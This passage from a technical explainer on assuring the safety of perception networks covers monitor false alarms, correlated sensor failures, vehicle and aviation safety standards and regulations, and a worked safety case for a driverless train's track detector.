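For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 105,000. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take about 315,000 independent good frames without a false alarm. The lowest false-alarm rate for the recogniser by Schmidt and colleagues was 0.2% when distinguishing other datasets from Cityscapes, and that was for detecting unfamiliar images, not errors.

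Engineers could require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. If the frames were independent, this would cut false alarms to one in a million, but consecutive frames are so alike that the real reduction would be much smaller. Engineers could also use the monitor only in conditions where errors are common. If the network misreads one frame in 1,000 on wet roads under a low sun, about one alarm in 11 or 12 would be correct in those conditions. This makes sense for known weaknesses, but it leaves the vehicle unmonitored in all other conditions.

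The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. If one alarm in 1,050 is correct, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is at least about 1,050 times as bad as the harm a needless response causes. Slowing down slightly might meet this condition, but emergency braking in traffic almost certainly would not.

### How often two channels fail together

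A second, complete perception channel can replace a wrong output as well as reveal it. If two channels each miss one object in 1,000 and their misses are independent, they miss the same object once in a million. If a tenth of their misses are shared, they miss together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. In general, for two channels with the same miss rate p,

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

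where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p at one in 1,000, a correlation of only 0.001 already doubles the joint rate to two in a million.

Redundancy is attractive partly because it seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. About 3,000 objects without a miss are enough to support a miss rate of one in 1,000 for each channel, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. Showing directly that both channels miss only one object in a million would take about 3 million objects. But the multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives an example in which two algorithms with different cameras each find 85% of vehicles. It puts the chance that both miss a vehicle at 2% and calls for test evidence that the failures are independent.

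Networks that use the same sensor's data often fail this condition. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that the errors of simple networks generally aren't independent enough for the calculation to work. It did not test physically different sensors, but it also warns against assuming that their errors are independent.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a camera detector and a lidar detector both missed the same object, using 187,544 annotated objects from nuScenes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's results.

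| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Within 10 metres, the lidar detector misses 16% of all objects but 28% of those the camera detector misses, so it is less reliable as a backup to the camera than its overall miss rate suggests.

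These miss rates are too high to describe a working vehicle, because they come from single frames and research detectors and count a badly placed box as a miss. Some of the correlation probably comes from objects hidden behind others, which neither sensor can see. The figures depend on the pair of detectors, and Cao and colleagues did not separate the results by weather or light. Even so, if each sensor had a miss rate of one in 1,000, a correlation of 0.16 would raise the joint miss rate from one in a million to about one in 6,200.

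A network with two sensors doesn't necessarily have two independent channels. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed all of an object's lidar points with 50% probability. Performance fell by about half for lidar-only detectors and for detectors that combined lidar with a camera, even though the objects were still visible in the camera images. The combined detectors had evidently learned to rely mostly on lidar.

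Faults can also affect the comparison between sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults, in which each sensor appears healthy but its measurements are shifted relative to the others'. The vehicle might then treat one pedestrian as two, or discard a correct detection because another sensor detects nothing at that spot.

### What a vehicle can do after an alarm

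Most studies of monitors don't cover what happens after the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues reviewed both monitors and the responses to their alarms, and found that the most common response is to switch to a simpler control system that does not use the suspect network. This is hard on a street, because a simple controller still needs data on where people are. In practice, systems that depend on vision usually hand control to a human or brake.

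If a driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation before taking over, a car at 110 km/h travels about 150 metres in that time. A driver who gets a false alarm every ten seconds would also soon start ignoring the alarms.

Braking to a stop works well at low speed on a clear road. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind. Stopping can also leave a vehicle in a dangerous place, as with the Zoox that stopped at an active fire scene and needed remote guidance to reverse. An aircraft can stop on the ground but not on its final approach. In an aircraft-taxiing experiment that Ferreira and colleagues cite, a monitoring system prevented every case in the test data where the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway.

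Less drastic responses are often safer. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance on a dry road from about 14 metres to 5, and does little harm if the alarm is false. The vehicle can also switch to a backup sensor, remove haze from the image, or use a less specific label, such as "vehicle" for an object that could be a car or a truck. In Tempe, a general label such as "moving obstacle" might have preserved the record of the pedestrian's movement. But the right response depends on the cause of the error, which many alarms do not identify.

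False alarms matter much less when engineers use a monitor to collect training data. In *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) note that detecting unusual scenes during the drive can avoid storing large amounts of ordinary driving data. At the rates above, reviewers would look at about 1,050 flagged frames for each misreading they find, instead of about 100,000 unselected ones. But they would never see the misreadings that the monitor misses, so a detector retrained on the flagged frames might keep making the same confident errors.

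## What do safety standards ask developers to show?

Tests, proofs and monitors all leave some misreadings undiscovered, so somebody has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Safety standards set out what developers must show first. Engineers wrote the older standards for machines whose parts break, and those standards fit perception networks badly.

### Faults in parts and networks that work as built

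ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers ask what each function could do wrong, rate how dangerous that would be in traffic, and add diagnostics or duplicate parts accordingly. They can calculate a failure rate for random hardware faults, and the usual target for the most dangerous failures is less than one per 100 million hours. Software does not wear out, so engineers instead trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test that code against the requirement.

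An automatic emergency braking system might fail to brake for the dark-clothed person on the wet road because its camera has failed. ISO 26262 handles this case well, since a diagnostic can detect the black image and warn the driver. But the system might also miss the person when the camera works, the chip multiplies correctly, the stored weights are exactly those that training produced, and no line of code contradicts its specification. The system is required to detect pedestrians, but nobody can divide that requirement into requirements for millions of individual weights.

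The usual methods of analysis are also harder to apply to neural networks. Fault tree analysis, for example, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Willers and colleagues note that engineers can hardly derive a causal relation between a network's input and its output, which makes it difficult, and sometimes infeasible, to identify the network's weaknesses and the causes of its failures. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) describe the problem as a "semantic gap" between the function that developers intend and the one they manage to specify.

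### Three documents for road vehicles

ISO 21448 fills this gap for cars. It first appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019, the version that Willers and colleagues used, and became a full standard in 2022. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, and sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
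|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The detector finds a person on a dry road at noon | The detector is known to miss people in dense fog |
| **Unknown** | An untested scene that the detector would handle | The wet-road scene, before anyone has discovered the problem |

Developers have to make both hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. They search for triggering conditions by analysis, test the ones they find, and change the system or restrict its use. This moves scenarios from the known hazardous area to the known safe one. For the unknown hazardous area, they set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harmful events, and use it to derive a validation target, such as a number of driving hours. ISO 21448 leaves these figures to the developer. It also requires developers to keep watching for new hazards once the vehicle is on the road.

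Deliberate attacks are outside its scope, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity. A patterned sticker on a stop sign doesn't fit neatly under either standard, because the attacker acts deliberately but doesn't break into a computer. If a company has separate safety and security teams, each could easily expect the other to deal with it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to artificial intelligence. (A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.) Developers have to turn the vehicle's safety requirements into testable properties of the network, including robustness and generalisation. They also have to treat each dataset as an engineering product with its own requirements, checks and maintenance. A gap in the recording plan, such as never driving in the rain, counts as a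 dataset defect that the developers should have found.

UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, applies to autonomous products in general. Philip Koopman, who used lottery tickets to explain edge cases, led its drafting. The standard requires a safety case and lists many topics. Developers must address each topic or explain why they left it out. The standard sets no pass mark for performance. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether claims in the safety case still hold. For example, if a safety case includes a claim that the detector misses fewer than one nearby pedestrian in 10,000, the company needs a way to find out when it misses more.

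### Aviation guidance in late 2026

Aviation has no finished equivalent. Werner and colleagues say the established standards for aircraft systems and software are insufficient for AI, because they were written for developers who work from requirements, whereas a network's behaviour comes from data. To address this, EASA proposes learning assurance, a set of activities meant to give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

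The operational design domain is central to safety standards. Developers have to state the range and distribution of each operating parameter, derive their data requirements from them, and show that their training and test datasets are complete and representative. Completeness and representativeness can conflict, because a representative set of 10,000 street images would probably contain no wet-road scene, while a complete set would need at least one. Developers therefore need either two test sets or a record of how to reweight one.

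EASA sets these objectives but does not prescribe the methods, so applicants must decide how to measure coverage. It commissioned research to help, and one of the three tasks in EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* covers corner cases and the completeness and representativeness of data. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how they will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

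The guidance is not yet binding. EASA describes the second issue of the concept paper, from March 2024, as not definitive, but can refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June 2026, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present, and took comments until 12 August.

Formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, EASA had not published its responses by September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

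The industry standard that should support these rules is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, has worked on AI since 2019. It is writing a standard, to be called both ED-324 and ARP6983, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. A draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, and the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's work programme gives June 2027 as the target for a companion document with supporting information.

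### United Nations and European law

Many countries approve vehicles under United Nations regulations. Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. An activated system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Whether this includes the wet-road scene depends on how specifically the scene is described. Engineers can foresee a person on a wet road, but the exact combination of glare, coat and posture that makes a particular network fail is much harder to foresee.

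The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. If adopted then, it could enter into force in January 2027 at the earliest. It would require audits of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, tests, and monitoring and reporting in service. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these regulations, so they would not bind an American robotaxi company at home.

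Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses rare and adversarial inputs more directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against inputs designed to make the model make mistakes, explicitly including adversarial examples.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act puts road vehicles, aircraft and trains in a separate list of products that already have their own safety laws, and most of its provisions do not apply to them. Instead, it amends those laws to require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when writing new rules under them. A car's detector therefore has no deadline for complying with Article 15. The requirement will apply to cars only through future vehicle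 rules, possibly in a different form. Aviation is further along, since EASA drafted its November 2025 proposal in response to this part of the Act.

### Which concerns matter for rare and adversarial inputs

Willers and colleagues list nine "safety concerns", underlying issues that may make a network unsafe or its safety hard to assess. Two are directly about rare and adversarial inputs, and four more affect whether anyone would notice the resulting errors.

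| Concern | Why it matters here | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Covers rare inputs directly | Planned data collection, targeted and random tests, updates after release |
| Brittleness | Covers noise, weather, rotation and deliberate attacks | A stated threat model, defences, targeted tests |
| Data that approximate the real world badly | Ordinary scenes can be rare in the data | A justified plan for collecting data |
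| Unreliable confidence | The network can be sure of a wrong answer | Calibration and uncertainty estimates |
| Test data too similar to training data | The test score hides failures on new scenes | Rules for separating the data |
| Metrics that ignore safety | An average hides a few dangerous misses | Metrics weighted by danger |

The remaining concerns are changes in the world over time, the opacity of networks, and label quality. They affect rare inputs, but no more than other inputs.

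For adversarial inputs, Willers and colleagues recommend starting with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do. Willers and colleagues consider changes to pixel values inside a car a probably negligible threat, because the attacker needs access to that car's computer. Stickers and other changes to the surroundings work on many cars at once. No threat model is right by default, so developers have to choose and justify their own until a standard defines one.

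An assessor can use the list to decide what to ask, but not to judge whether the answers are good enough. Willers and colleagues say it is still an open question when a specific concern has been sufficiently mitigated, because many of the thresholds cannot be calculated. They look to standardisation to set these thresholds, but ISO 21448 leaves its acceptance criteria to developers and UL 4600 sets no pass mark.

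### One concern in the case for a driverless train

The safety case is the document that has to bring all this together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the train stops for obstacles". Evidence consists of test results, proofs or records, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In older engineering, the argument relies on a complete specification and a known set of ways to fail. Generative AI, the paper's main subject, lacks both, and so does a pedestrian detector.

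Schnitzer and colleagues work through part of such a case for a driverless regional train studied by the German research project safe.trAIn. One component is a track detector, which assigns 1 to every pixel of a camera image that shows the track and 0 to every other pixel. They start with a general concern, divide it into goals, turn each goal into a requirement that is either met or not, and then collect the evidence.

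One of the concerns is a lack of robustness. A standard on AI terminology defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which nobody could test. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore divide it into three goals:

| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to adversarial attacks is not relevant to this train | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve an argument to that effect | A written argument |
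| The detector is robust to adverse conditions in the domain | Performance reaches a set threshold in every condition | Tests on altered images |
| A search has found no unknown weaknesses | Performance reaches a set threshold on the images from that search | Results on those images |

The second goal illustrates each step in turning a goal into a number. The team uses the operational design domain to derive six kinds of condition: sensor noise, adverse lighting, dust or droplets on the lens, adverse weather, partial occlusion and geometric changes. Real images are scarce for many of these, so engineers alter existing ones, for example by lowering the brightness. This gives a test set D_i for each condition i.

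They score the detector by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels marked as track in both masks / pixels marked as track in either mask

The two masks are the detector's output and the annotation. If each contains 10,000 track pixels and they share 9,000, the IoU is 9,000/11,000, or 0.82. The mean over a test set is the performance indicator, PI, and the requirement is

PI(D_i) ≥ v_i for every condition i

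where v_i is a threshold that the team sets in advance. If the detector falls short in the fog, say, engineers improve it and repeat the test until it passes. The result then becomes evidence in the safety case.

### Where the train's safety case rests on judgement

Experts have to choose v_i, so the inequality is less objective than it looks. Schnitzer and colleagues give no value, but say the choice should reflect how likely and how severe each condition is. They also warn that a definite threshold for one component can create false confidence, because its effect on the whole train's safety may be unclear.

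A detector can meet a threshold for mean IoU even if it misses the track entirely in some images. Suppose the threshold in fog is 0.95, and the detector has an IoU of 0.96 on 990 foggy images and 0 on the other ten. Its mean IoU is 0.9504, so it passes.

The metric also gives very little weight to distant track. On a straight, level line, the track's width in the image and its depth below the horizon are both inversely proportional to distance, so the track area beyond a given distance falls with the square of that distance. If the camera sees the track from 10 metres ahead, everything beyond 300 metres makes up (10/300)², or about 0.1%, of the track pixels. A detector that missed only those pixels would still have an IoU of about 0.999. A train braking at 1 m/s² from 120 km/h needs about 560 metres to stop. If the train uses the mask to decide whether an obstacle is on its line, the requirement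 hardly tests the part of the image that matters most for braking. Engineers who notice this problem could fix it by scoring each distance range separately.

Developers must also judge which conditions to test together. The requirement covers the six kinds of condition one at a time, but they can occur in 63 combinations, so tests that only meet the requirement would miss a failure that needs two or more of them at once.

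Developers also need to justify using the altered images, and Schnitzer and colleagues propose two further requirements for this. The detector's mean performance must differ by no more than a threshold between real and synthetic images, and so must the patterns of activity inside the network. The shortage of real images that limits other simulated tests also limits both comparisons.

A detector passes the search for unknown weaknesses if it does well on the images that the search produces, so a careless search makes the requirement easier to meet than a thorough one. A pass therefore means little unless the safety case also shows that the search is good at finding failures, for instance by testing it on a detector in which engineers have planted a weakness.

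The adversarial requirement has no metric. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude attacks because the project's risk analysis found a negligible likelihood that an attacker would try to hijack the train this way. They add that researchers still question the benefit of testing for such attacks and hardening a model against them. The risk analysis may well be right, since there are much simpler ways to stop a train. Excluding attacks on that basis might even satisfy Article 15, which requires security measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks.

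But an argument about attackers covers only errors that need an attacker. In the rendered scenes by Madan and colleagues, slightly moving the camera could cause an error, and a camera on a moving train changes position constantly. The geometric changes in the second goal cover some of these movements, but if engineers choose the changes at random, they may miss errors that a search would find. The safety case could exclude deliberate attacks and still require an adversarial search over camera positions.

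Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that dividing a concern into goals can lose information and that it is hard to show that a list of conditions is complete, and they do not claim that their metrics are sufficient.

### Is a list of mitigated concerns enough?

Developers and assessors disagree about what evidence is enough to justify a release. Some argue that a developer can justify one by systematically identifying the known concerns, reducing each one and documenting the evidence. Schnitzer and colleagues come close to this position, although they describe their method as only one part of a complete safety case. Others argue that such a list does not address failures nobody has thought of, so a release also needs either a numerical limit on the rate of those failures or monitoring that would reveal them in service.

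The best argument for the list is that the alternative, a statistical estimate, may be unattainable. Schnitzer and colleagues say that a cautious estimate would take an impractical number of test samples. The EU's 2022 rules on approving fully automated vehicles give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure directly would take 30 million hours without a death. A hundred vehicles running day and night would need 34 years, and their software would change many times over that period.

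Supporters can also point out that safety engineers have never measured a failure rate for most ordinary software. Regulators accepted the code that aircraft use because its developers followed a strict process and checked it against its requirements. If process evidence is enough for aircraft software, it seems inconsistent to demand statistical proof for a network.

Process evidence is weaker for a network than for ordinary software. In ordinary software, a reviewer can compare a line of code with the requirement it implements, and a mismatch is an error even if it has never caused a failure. A reviewer who examines a network's weights learns almost nothing about whether it will detect a person on a wet road. Process evidence can show that engineers collected data carefully and tested thoroughly, but the link between that work and correct behaviour is statistical. Schnitzer and colleagues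 concede that addressing the concerns does not provide an estimate of the probability of harm.

A numerical limit also has weaknesses. Experts have to judge whether its assumptions hold, and it doesn't help engineers find the cause of a failure. A developer who knew only that the failure rate was low might not know that the detector struggles with dark coats, and so could not predict how it would perform when the fleet moved to a city with darker winters.

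Developers could combine the two by counting how often testing still reveals new hazardous conditions. Suppose engineers record 100,000 independent trips and find five hazardous triggering conditions that each occurred on exactly one trip. By the Good-Turing formula, the chance that the next trip will involve a new kind of hazardous condition is about 5 in 100,000. This roughly estimates the unknown hazardous area in ISO 21448 without waiting for fatal crashes. However, it includes only failures that somebody notices, and each software update makes the older trips less informative.

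Monitoring after release covers far more driving than any test programme. UL 4600, EASA's guidance and the planned UN regulation all include it in some form. Critics object that it exposes the public to failures the developer has not yet found, and recalls of driverless vehicles show that this happens. Supporters reply that every new vehicle has undiscovered faults, and that a company can start with a small fleet and track near misses instead of waiting for crashes.

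A small fleet limits the harm from failures but slows their discovery. If a triggering condition occurs on one trip in 100,000, a hundred vehicles that each make 20 trips a day will encounter it about once every 50 days on average. A fleet of 4,000 will encounter it almost once a day. A company that expands after a few weeks without failures may have seen none because its fleet was too small to encounter the condition in that time.
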